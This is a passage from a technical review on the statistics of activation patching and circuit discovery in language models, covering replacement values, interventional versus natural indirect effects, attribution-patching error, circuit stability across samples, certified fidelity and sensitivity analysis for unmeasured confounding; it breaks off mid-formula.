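Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they penalise the patched activation's distance from the average of natural activations that already have the intended values of the relevant variables. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the accuracy of the patches.

They measured the benefit more closely on artificial activations with ten classes, two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. Training with a version of the penalty alone, instead of the usual objective, reduced divergence along the meaningful coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.7% with the usual objective and 99.9% with the penalty. The penalty also helped when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of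 the variance in accuracy on the other group, but those runs used three different training objectives, which may explain some of this relationship.

The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, as the paper acknowledges. The target is also an average of natural activations, and the ReLU network processes such an average differently from the individual activations.

### What each replacement value measures

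To remove a component's contribution, researchers have to insert some value in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several options and points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Each option measures a different effect. In the table, a is the clean prompt, and each effect is the drop in a clean run's output.

| Replacement | Effect measured | Does the component take this value naturally? |
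|---|---|---|
| Zero | Y(a) − Y(a, 0), the effect of forcing a fixed value | Usually not |
| Mean over reference prompts | Y(a) − Y(a, m̄), where m̄ is the mean | Usually not |
| Constant chosen to minimise the model's loss | The effect of forcing that constant | Usually not |
| Random noise with the component's usual mean and spread | The effect of forcing a random value | Rarely |
| Value from a run with noise added to the input | TIE, with the noisy input as a' | Only on an input that isn't text |
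| Value from a randomly drawn prompt | Y(a) − Y(a, G), where G is the random value | Yes |
| Value from the matched corrupted prompt | TIE | Yes |

Patching a component's value from the matched clean run into a corrupted run gives the pure indirect effect (PIE). Even when the model can produce that value without intervention, it may not be able to produce it together with the corrupted run's activations on the paths that bypass the component.

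Usually no single prompt produces the mean activation, so mean ablation gives neither a PIE nor a TIE, and its result can be very different from both. Suppose a head outputs 1 on the clean prompt, 1 on half of the corrupted prompts and −1 on the rest, and later layers square this number. Inserting the value from any corrupted prompt leaves the output at 1, so every TIE is 0. Inserting the mean, which is 0, lowers the output to 0, so mean ablation gives an effect of 1. If the later layers were linear, mean ablation would give the average TIE over the corrupted prompts.

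*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean over reference prompts and its deviation from that mean on the current prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation also removes the mean. If a head has the same output on every prompt, its pure indirect effect (PIE) and total indirect effect (TIE) are both zero, but zeroing its output could still severely impair the model.

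*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for ablations of a model's weights. In its idealised model, the effect of patching depends on the difference between a component's values on two prompts, while the effect of ablation depends on its value on the prompt being run, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If a component's value is 5 on the prompt being run and 5.5 on the other, patching changes it by 0.5 and ablation changes it by 5. If the values are 0 and 4, patching changes it by 4 and ablation leaves it unchanged.

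The choice of replacement values can decide whether a circuit seems to work. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a circuit's components and replaced the activations of all the others. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were values from other inputs. The paper attributes the higher rate with zeros to the removal of components that oppose the predicted token, an effect unrelated to the circuit's quality.

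The choice of replacement value also affects the search for IOI backup heads. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by ordinary single ablations, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head was 60% with zeros, 69% with resampled values, 70% with noise and 75% with means. The ranking from the paper's own method was stable across all four. The resampled values came from any token position, so a head at the end of the sentence could receive a value that it normally produces only at the start.

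*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses "resample ablation" to mean a random draw, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it to mean the value from the matched corrupted prompt. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that the replacement value can change which circuit a search finds. Researchers often leave the choice of replacement value implicit, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026).

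### Random draws in medicine and in patching

Statisticians also replace mediator values with random draws. Let G(a') be a value drawn at random from the distribution of M(a') among people with the same covariates C. The interventional indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{TIE}^R = E[Y(a,G(a))] - E[Y(a,G(a'))]$$

A treated patient thus receives a mediator value typical of similar untreated people, rather than the value this patient would have had without treatment. Estimating the effect doesn't require cross-world independence and is still possible when the treatment affects a confounder, as the JOBS II workshops might affect confidence.

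Running a clean prompt with a head's value resampled from a random corrupted prompt gives Y(a, G(a')). Patching researchers usually subtract this from the ordinary clean run, Y(a), but the interventional effect subtracts it from Y(a, G(a)), where the head's value comes from some other clean prompt. Y(a) and Y(a, G(a)) can differ greatly because composition doesn't hold for random draws, as *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) notes.

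If a set of IOI prompts uses hundreds of different names, a Name Mover value taken from another prompt will usually write the wrong name, whether that prompt is clean or corrupted. The interventional effect is therefore close to zero, even though ordinary resample ablation shows a large fall. Drawing values only from prompts with the same names, which corresponds to conditioning on C, would avoid this.

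The mismatch also matters in social science. In *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024) analysed a trial that gave families vouchers to move out of poor neighbourhoods. They estimated a total effect on mental health of 0.084. When they replaced the mediators (neighbourhood poverty and number of moves) with random draws, the total effect was 0.002. They call these estimates illustrative because they lacked access to the restricted data.

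### Mediation that happens to nobody

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, raises a more basic objection. A measure of mediation should be zero if the treatment doesn't affect anyone's outcome through the mediator. The interventional effect can be nonzero even then, because the treatment may change the mediator in some people while the mediator changes the outcome only in others.

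A version for patching needs two equally common kinds of prompt pair.

| Kind of pair | Head's clean value | Head's corrupted value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | Always 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | Equals the head's value |

Matched patching gives an effect of zero for every pair. In pairs of the first kind, later layers don't use the head's value, and in pairs of the second kind, that value doesn't change. If the researcher instead denoises each corrupted run with a clean value from a random pair, half of these values are 1. They raise the output in pairs of the second kind, so the output rises by 1/4 on average. The researcher would conclude that the head carries the effect of the prompt change, though it doesn't for any pair.

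Yu and colleagues give a formula for the error. For a randomised treatment and a mediator that is either 0 or 1,

$$\mathrm{TIE}-\mathrm{TIE}^R=\mathrm{Cov}\big(M(a)-M(a'),\;Y(a,1)-Y(a,0)\big)$$

The covariance is negative when the units whose mediator responds most to the treatment are those whose outcome responds least to the mediator. In the patching example it is −1/4.

Defenders of interventional effects had already argued that such a complete separation would be extremely unusual. Miles shows that if it is ruled out, the interventional effect is zero whenever there is no mediation, but it can still have the wrong sign. In simple simulations by Yu and colleagues, the natural and interventional effects had opposite signs over part of the range they tried. Language models may well produce such a covariance, since a head that is active on one kind of text may affect the output only on another.

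Nabi and Benkeser, in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, describe the interventional effect as answering the policy question of what would happen if one group's mediator distribution were replaced by another's, and add that it need not represent how the treatment works. Medical researchers often accept this limitation because they can't estimate the natural effect. A patching researcher with matched prompts can compute the natural effect directly, so they don't have this reason to use random draws. Ordinary text may have no obvious matched prompt, and resampling then at least gives the head a value that it takes on real inputs. The result isn't an indirect effect, but it usefully indicates how much the output depends on the head's value fitting this particular text.

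## From a sample of prompts to a claim about the model

A patched run gives the exact effect for one pair of prompts. Papers usually report an average over hundreds or thousands of pairs, and readers often take that average as a fact about the whole task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separate the effect on one pair from the population average that circuit researchers are usually after. Let TIE with the subscript i be a component's noising effect on pair i, and let D be the population of pairs, which in practice is often a program that fills names and places into sentence templates. The average effect is

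$$\mu = E_{i\sim D}[\mathrm{TIE}_i]$$

and the mean of n sampled pairs estimates it with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs. More pairs make this estimate more precise. They don't bring it any closer to the average over a different population, such as the sentences that people actually write.

Applying a result to untested prompts requires exchangeability. Tested and untested prompts are exchangeable if swapping some of one for some of the other would not change the distribution of results. Random draws from a single generator satisfy this automatically. (Epidemiologists use the same word when they compare treated and untreated patients.)

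If the new prompts come from a different population, the researcher needs transportability, which means being able to calculate the effect in the new population from the old results and from what is known about how the two populations differ. In the simplest case, prompts fall into groups, the average effect in each group g is the same in both populations, and only the proportions differ. Then

$$\mu^{*} = \sum_g P^{*}(g)\,\mu_g$$

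where the stars refer to the new population. Every group in the new population must also occur in the old one, which is a positivity requirement for prompts.

### A mean of zero that hides two groups

IOI sentences come in two name orders. In the usual example, the indirect object, "Mary", comes first, and researchers call this order ABBA. Swapping the two opening names gives the other order, BABA. Suppose denoising some head has opposite effects on the logit difference in ABBA and BABA sentences.

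| Name order | Denoising effect | Share of the sample | Share of the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | +0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| BABA | −0.6 | 50% | 20% |

The sample mean is 0. With 1,000 pairs, its standard error is 0.6/√1000 = 0.019, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.04. The interval is valid, but a researcher who relied on it would leave the head out of the circuit, even though the head matters for every prompt. In the new population the mean is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, which doesn't describe any single prompt either. The standard deviation of 0.6 shows that the effects vary, but the researcher has to look at the groups separately to find out why. If the new population also contains passive sentences, reweighting these two groups won't give the right mean.

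Real prompts do fall into such groups. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt by working backwards from attention weights, without patching. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster. The Name Mover L9H9 appears in both, but the signals it receives point in partly opposite directions. In the representative BABA circuit, the signal seems to mark the second item of a pair, which is the indirect object. In the ABBA one, it seems to reflect more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive. L9H9's own effect needn't change sign between the groups, but a component that supplies its signal in one group could be useless in the other. In Pythia-160M, the circuits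 cluster by wording instead.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit using one sentence and patched it in another to make plural verbs more likely, but the model came to favour singular verbs instead.

Grouping also affects how much evidence a large sample provides. Suppose the average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, and effects vary within each template by the same amount. A researcher who draws 1,000 prompts from eight templates, 125 from each, and ignores the grouping gets a standard error of 0.013. For a claim about new templates the standard error is

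$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{8}+\frac{0.3^2}{1000}} = 0.106,$$

about eight times as large, and nearly all of it comes from having only eight templates. The IOI replication by Kadu and colleagues, with 24 new prompts from eight templates, is therefore closer to a sample of eight than of 24 if the question is whether the result holds for other templates.

### How much the exact effects vary

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact noising effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, where an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another, on individual inputs from the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. Their score is the patched run minus the clean run, so it is the negative of the TIE. For many edges, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the size of the mean, a coefficient of variation of 0.5.

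They conclude that a component's causal effect is a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property of the component. The variation is real, since each effect is computed exactly. But with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, 100 independent pairs are enough to estimate the average with a standard error of 5% of the mean. The head-level effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in the IOI circuit vary more, with a standard deviation larger than the mean PIE for most heads. Both results can be right, because these are denoising effects of whole heads.

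### Attribution patching

Exact effects are expensive because each edge needs its own patched run on every prompt. Many circuit searches use attribution patching instead, which estimates the result of the patch from a gradient and never runs it. Let f(m) be the output of the corrupted run as a function of one component's value, with the bypass left alone. If the corrupted value is m' and the clean value is m' + δ, the PIE is f(m' + δ) − f(m'). The estimate takes three steps:

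1. Run the network on both prompts and save every component's value.
2. In the corrupted run, compute the gradient of the output with respect to each component. One backward pass does this for all of them.
3. Multiply each component's gradient by its δ.

A Taylor expansion shows what this leaves out:

$$f(m'+\delta)-f(m') = \underbrace{\nabla f(m')\cdot\delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

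H is the Hessian of f at m'. Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly as the component moves from its corrupted value to its clean value. Taking the gradient in the clean run approximates the TIE instead.

Suppose f(m) = m², m' = 1 and δ = 2. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4 and omits the quadratic term, which is also 4. This error comes from the curvature of f as the component alone moves, whereas INT depends on how the component's effect changes as the bypass moves. Either can occur without the other. For example, if the output is the product of the component and its bypass, attribution patching is exact even though the two interact.

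Earlier fixes for the error in attribution patching concentrated on local nonlinearity, such as the curvature of a neuron's activation function. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Using the local curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%, so they computed the quadratic term for the full network.

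The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides δ into five parts and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
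| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The correction works well for IOI in two of these models. On factual recall, it removes only 6% to 23% of the error across the five models tested, even with five steps.

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubles the error because the patch moves the activation too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. The correction also increases the error for f(m) = 3m − 5m² + 3m³ when m goes from 0 to 1. The true effect is 1, the first-order estimate is 3, and adding the quadratic term gives −2. Splitting the change into two equal steps, each with its own quadratic term, gives 0.25. The error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so five steps give 0.88.

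It's not clear when anyone should use the correction, though, because someone who distrusts a first-order estimate could patch the component exactly with one forward pass. By Zhang and Wang's count, correcting one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and the five-step version repeats this five times. They also propose a reliability score for deciding which components need correcting, but its formula contains the same quadratic term, so scoring a component takes as much computation as correcting it.

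The diagnosis is still useful because it shows that a first-order ranking can miss a head that matters. L4H11, one of the two Previous Token heads in the IOI circuit, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who ran exact patches only on the top 20 heads of the first-order ranking would not have tested L4H11.

### Circuits found on different samples

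Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses this first-order approximation to score every edge. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP raised the coefficient of variation from about 0.5 to above 1, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

They then examined how this affects the circuits. They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement (a bootstrap) and searched for a circuit with each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. They averaged the results over three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B) and up to three tasks.

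| What changed | Average overlap of two circuits | Inputs where the circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

They suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average of 0.561 is well below that.

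A modest uncertainty in each edge's average can have this result because the search keeps only the highest-ranked edges. If many edges score close to the cutoff, slightly different averages will select different ones. The ordering of the rows is harder to explain, because drawing new datasets should change a circuit at least about as much as resampling a single dataset of the same size. The paper's interpretation is that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, but the rows may not be comparable. The paraphrasing row is not comparable to the others because its average leaves out subject-verb agreement.

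The search settings also affected which circuit was found. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10. These circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet had almost the same error rates (19% and 20%). For IOI in the same model, the lowest overlap was 0.071. This is weaker evidence because the IOI circuits, which had at most 12 edges, disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so none of them explained the behaviour.

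### Several circuits or several mechanisms

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that some of this instability comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each point between the two prompts, even if the activation hardly changes there. They instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changes around that point. With this method, circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

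They also think that the very poor scores circuits get on some individual prompts are mostly harmless. The usual score divides the circuit's error by the change in the full model's output. If changing the prompt shifts the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is 0.2 and the relative error is 20. If the shifts are 0.5 and 0.7, the gap is still 0.2, but the relative error is 0.4.

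Differences between templates may not be harmless. In GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. This seems to contradict the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases.

The results may be compatible because a circuit found on a mixture of templates can be stable and still contain several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that such mixing is possible by combining two tasks, arithmetic and remembering which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model whose edges all carry corrupted values.

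| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. A researcher who had only the mixed dataset would see a faithful circuit and no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then in effect tested transport within tasks. They wrote variants of each task, for example with three people instead of two or with passive sentences, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Out of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7. The box task accounts for 101 of the pairs. For IOI, the counts were 3, 14 and 4, in the same order. Transfer in only one direction doesn't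 prove there are two mechanisms, since one circuit may contain the other. The clearest evidence for separate mechanisms therefore comes from the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches the opposite conclusion about a different kind of variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model has to continue a series of unrelated words once it begins to repeat. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three circuits extracted from the same frequency band, yet these circuits did about as well on one another's test data as on their own.

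Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the edges found in only one frequency band and added them to the core shared by all conditions. This raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on the band the edges came from. To check whether their tests might miss real differences, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure detected two mechanisms. Transfer in the main experiment was imperfect. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. They attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

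The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's main evidence for separate template mechanisms is low overlap between circuits, but the copying experiment shows that circuits with low overlap can do the same job. The failed transfers in Rai and colleagues' study are harder to dismiss. The studies also vary different things. Changing word frequency preserves the prompt's structure, whereas changing the template can move the answer to a different position. It seems reasonable to treat prompts that differ only in their words as roughly exchangeable, at least for simple copying, and to test transfer before assuming the same of prompts that differ in structure.

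Stability also depends on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built a circuit for each example from the top-scoring 10% of parts, then measured how much of it consisted of parts that recur in at least half of the task's examples. The median share was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. But a stable circuit is not necessarily specific to its task, since a circuit containing the entire network would be perfectly stable. Removing a task's own heads and MLPs lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing those of another task.

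### Certified fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to attach a guarantee to an average of this kind. The researcher first declares a population of tests, which consists of a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. Each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the guarantee concerns the mean score over both distributions. For patching, the score is the share of the total effect that restoring a set of heads recovers:

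$$\frac{Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')}{Y(a)-Y(a')} = \frac{\mathrm{PIE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at the data, at a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred prompts and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true mean at all sample sizes simultaneously. In the efficient version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the mean. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The confidence sequence therefore excludes any value against which the gambler does so. Researchers can also sample suspected failures more often, as long as they reweight the results to match the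 declared distribution.

For a set of 13 IOI heads in GPT-2 small, this method certified an average recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests and at least 0.95 after 357. A simpler method that ignores the observed variance needed 1,875 tests for the first threshold and didn't reach the second within 2,000.

A high certified mean also limits the size of any hidden group of prompts with low recovery. Because no score exceeds 1, a mean of at least 0.95 implies that at most 10% of tests have a recovery of 0.5 or less. A template that makes up a fifth of the population therefore can't score that low on every test, but one that makes up 2% could. The guarantee doesn't cover templates that the generator never produces.

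The limits on the score can also distort small effects. If the total effect is 3 for every prompt in the ABBA and BABA example, the head's recovery is 0.2 in one group and −0.2 in the other. Raising the negative value to 0 gives an average of 0.1, so with enough tests the method would certify a positive recovery for a head whose mean effect is zero.

Changing the distribution of interventions can reverse a conclusion. Asiaee tested a compressed version of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The compressed version kept 256 of the 512 hidden units. The test swapped some of these units' values between images and checked whether the compressed and original networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The method certified agreement of at least 95% in the first case but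 could not certify 90% in the second. A further adjustment is needed when researchers scan many components and report the best one. For 144 heads, the simplest adjustment is to divide the 5% error rate by 144.

Asiaee distinguishes estimating a causal quantity from showing that an explanation has identified the right causal structure. The method does only the first. Restoring the clean outputs of just three Name Mover heads recovered an estimated 96.4% of the total effect, and after 840 tests the method certified that they recover at least 95%. But those outputs already reflect earlier computation, so the certificate would be just as valid if the Name Movers could do nothing without the S-Inhibition heads.

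## Sensitivity analysis for patching results

Confidence intervals and certificates account for sampling error in the choice of prompts, but they are valid only if every other assumption holds. Sensitivity analysis measures how badly one of those assumptions would have to fail to change the conclusion. In mediation studies, the doubtful assumption is usually that nothing unmeasured confounds the mediator and the outcome, and Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser consider a sensitivity analysis of it crucial. Two of the available methods are simple enough to do by hand.

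### Correlated errors

The method of Imai and colleagues starts from two linear regressions, one for the mediator and one for the outcome:

$$M = \alpha + \beta A + e_M, \qquad Y = \kappa + \theta A + \gamma M + e_Y$$

Here β is the effect of the treatment on the mediator and γ is the effect of the mediator on the outcome, so the indirect effect is βγ. The errors e stand for everything else that affects M and Y. In the JOBS II trial, earlier depression would make people less likely to find work and more depressed afterwards. If nobody had measured earlier depression, it would push the two errors in opposite directions.

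The sensitivity parameter is ρ, the correlation between the errors. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The data can't confirm this, because every value between −1 and 1 fits them equally well. The researcher therefore recalculates the indirect effect for a range of values of ρ.

This takes one more regression, of Y on A alone, with error e_T. Let r be the correlation between e_M and e_T, and let σ_M and σ_T be their standard deviations. Then

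$$\text{indirect effect} = \beta\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_M}\left(r-\rho\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

If ρ is 0, this is the ordinary estimate. The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r, because if the mediator had no effect on the outcome, any correlation left between them after allowing for the treatment would have to come from confounding. The value to report is therefore r, which the researcher can calculate from the data.

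Imai and colleagues applied the method to a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, in which 136 students watched one of two versions of a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The mediator was how important the students considered public order, and the outcome was their tolerance of Klan speeches and rallies. The public-order version raised the mediator by 0.674 points and lowered tolerance by 0.540. The estimated indirect effect was −0.510 (95% interval −0.969 to −0.051).

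This effect stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68, though the 95% interval begins to include zero at −0.49. Imai and colleagues were worried about confounding by political ideology, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to the Klan. But that would make ρ positive, and the true indirect effect would then be even more negative than the estimate. Only a confounder that made students care more about order and tolerate the Klan less could explain the result away.

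We can judge how large −0.68 is from ρ², which equals the share of the remaining variation in the mediator that the confounder explains, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. Since 0.68² is about 0.46, the confounder would have to explain, for example, about 68% of both, or 46% of one and all of the other. (Imai and colleagues give a minimum of 27.7%, which is more cautious than their formula requires.) By contrast, in *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, a study of where Australian doctors work, the indirect effect reaches zero at a ρ of about 0.10, so a confounder that explained about 10% of each would be enough.

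The method assumes that the PIE and the TIE are equal, and it covers only confounders that precede the treatment. It also depends heavily on the linear model. Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis with binary variables and no linear model. They defined a person's type as their full set of potential outcomes, and compared people with high and low mediator values under the same treatment. Their new parameter was the largest difference in any type's share between these two groups. The sign of the effect became uncertain when this difference reached only about 0.02. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from the linear model.

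### The bounding factor and the E-value

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) doesn't assume a model. In the simplest case, the outcome either happens or doesn't, as with lung cancer, and every effect is a ratio of two probabilities. Two other ratios describe the unmeasured confounder U.

- RR_UY compares treated people who have the same mediator value. It is the highest probability of the outcome at any value of U, divided by the lowest.
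- RR_AU compares treated with untreated people who have the same mediator value. It is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common among the treated.

In each case, the researcher takes the largest ratio over all mediator values. The second ratio can exceed 1 even if the treatment is random, because comparing people with the same mediator value creates an association between the treatment and U. In the example of the unseen coin, all untreated people with M = 1 have a coin showing 1, but only half of the treated people with M = 1 do. (That example is as bad as confounding can be, since both ratios are infinite.)

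The bounding factor combines the two ratios:

$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{RR_{AU}\times RR_{UY}}{RR_{AU}+RR_{UY}-1}$$

The bounding factor (BF) never exceeds the smaller of the two ratios, and if both are 2, it is 4/3. Ding and VanderWeele prove that, on the ratio scale, the true PDE is at least the estimated PDE divided by BF, and the true TIE is at most the estimated TIE times BF. They also allow the labels of the two exposure levels to be swapped, which turns the second result into a lower bound on the PIE.

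The proof assumes that the measured covariates and U together account for all confounding and make cross-world independence hold, and that U is independent of the treatment given the covariates. U can stand for any number of variables of any type, as long as the treatment doesn't affect them.

A researcher who doesn't want to guess the two ratios can calculate how large they would have to be to explain an estimate away. Let E be the estimated ratio, and suppose both confounding ratios equal R. Confounding can explain the whole estimate when BF reaches E:

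$$\frac{R^2}{2R-1}=E \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R = E+\sqrt{E(E-1)}$$

This R is the E-value. For an observed ratio of 1.5, it is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. If one of the confounding ratios is smaller than that, the other has to be larger. If one is 1.6, for example, the other must be at least 9. If either is below 1.5, confounding can't fully explain the estimate, however large the other is.

Ding and VanderWeele's example concerns gene variants on chromosome 15 that raise the risk of lung cancer. The variants might act through smoking or in some other way. An earlier study estimated the direct effect at 1.72 (95% interval 1.34 to 2.21) and the indirect effect through smoking at 1.03. To explain away the direct effect, both ratios would have to exceed 1.72, and at least one would have to reach 2.83. Ratios of 2.02 would be enough to move the lower end of the interval to 1.

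Earlier evidence suggested that the variants have little effect on smoking, so Ding and VanderWeele also considered an RR_AU of at most 1.40. RR_UY would then have to reach 8.93 to move the lower end of the interval to 1. They give 11.47 as the value needed to explain away the estimate itself, but this must be a mistake, because the bounding factor can't exceed 1.40 and so no value of RR_UY would be enough.

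E-values are often much smaller. In *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, the E-values of the significant effects ranged from 1.29, for an indirect effect on sleep, to just under 2, for a direct effect on tobacco use. The researchers concluded that a fairly weak confounder could explain their findings. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) argues that such ratios are hard to interpret because nobody knows the scale of an unmeasured confounder. It favours measuring confounding by the share of variation the confounder explains.

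### Where these methods apply to a network

Neither method has any confounding to measure when a researcher patches a whole head, because the runs with and without the patch use the same prompt, so any potential confounder, like the unseen coin, stays fixed. An E-value for L9H9's effect would therefore assess the weakness of an inference that the researcher did not make. Methods for confounding between the exposure and the outcome, such as the one Peña (2021) proposes in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, are just as irrelevant, because the researcher chooses the prompt.

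There are also practical obstacles. Imai and colleagues' method assumes that the PIE equals the TIE, which is far from true for L9H9. Ding and VanderWeele's method requires a non-negative outcome, but a logit difference can be negative.

The methods do become relevant when a researcher infers an effect from recorded activations. Suppose a company releases logs that show how active one SAE feature was on each request and whether the model refused, but doesn't release the model. The treatment is whether the request was harmful, and the feature is the proposed mediator. If the mediation formula gives a PIE ratio of 1.5 for refusals, the E-value is 2.37. Request length is a plausible confounder because it could affect both the feature and the refusal. The logs also omit the rest of the activation, including near-duplicate features and the SAE's reconstruction error, which could be confounders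 too.

Imai and colleagues' method suits a feature that a researcher chose by correlation. If the feature's activity has a correlation of 0.3 with a refusal score after controlling for the treatment, confounding could explain the whole indirect effect when ρ reaches 0.3. A property of the requests that explained 30% of the remaining variation in both the activity and the score would be enough.

Neither the E-value nor ρ covers confounders that the treatment affects. In a transformer, these include almost everything upstream of the feature, such as an early signal that the request mentions a weapon. A researcher who can run the model should therefore patch the feature instead of calculating an E-value for it.

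### Published sensitivity analyses in interpretability

No patching paper appears to have used either method. Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers more broadly, for any test of the assumptions behind their causal claims. Three papers included partial sensitivity analyses, and none included a test that could have falsified an assumption. These counts may not represent the field, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. In another 30 papers, two coders found no section devoted to such assumptions, but they worked from titles and abstracts, so they could easily have missed one. Lin and Liu propose that authors list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

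*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, but it examines a change in the data, not patching.

The closest published analogue for circuits is the work of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*. They ask how many prompts someone could add, delete or replace without changing which components a search selects. Their method deletes each prompt at random with probability p_del, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this many times. It keeps a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, rejects it if the search leaves it out in more than τ of them, and otherwise makes no decision. With high confidence, every decision it does make stays the same for up to

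$$\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$
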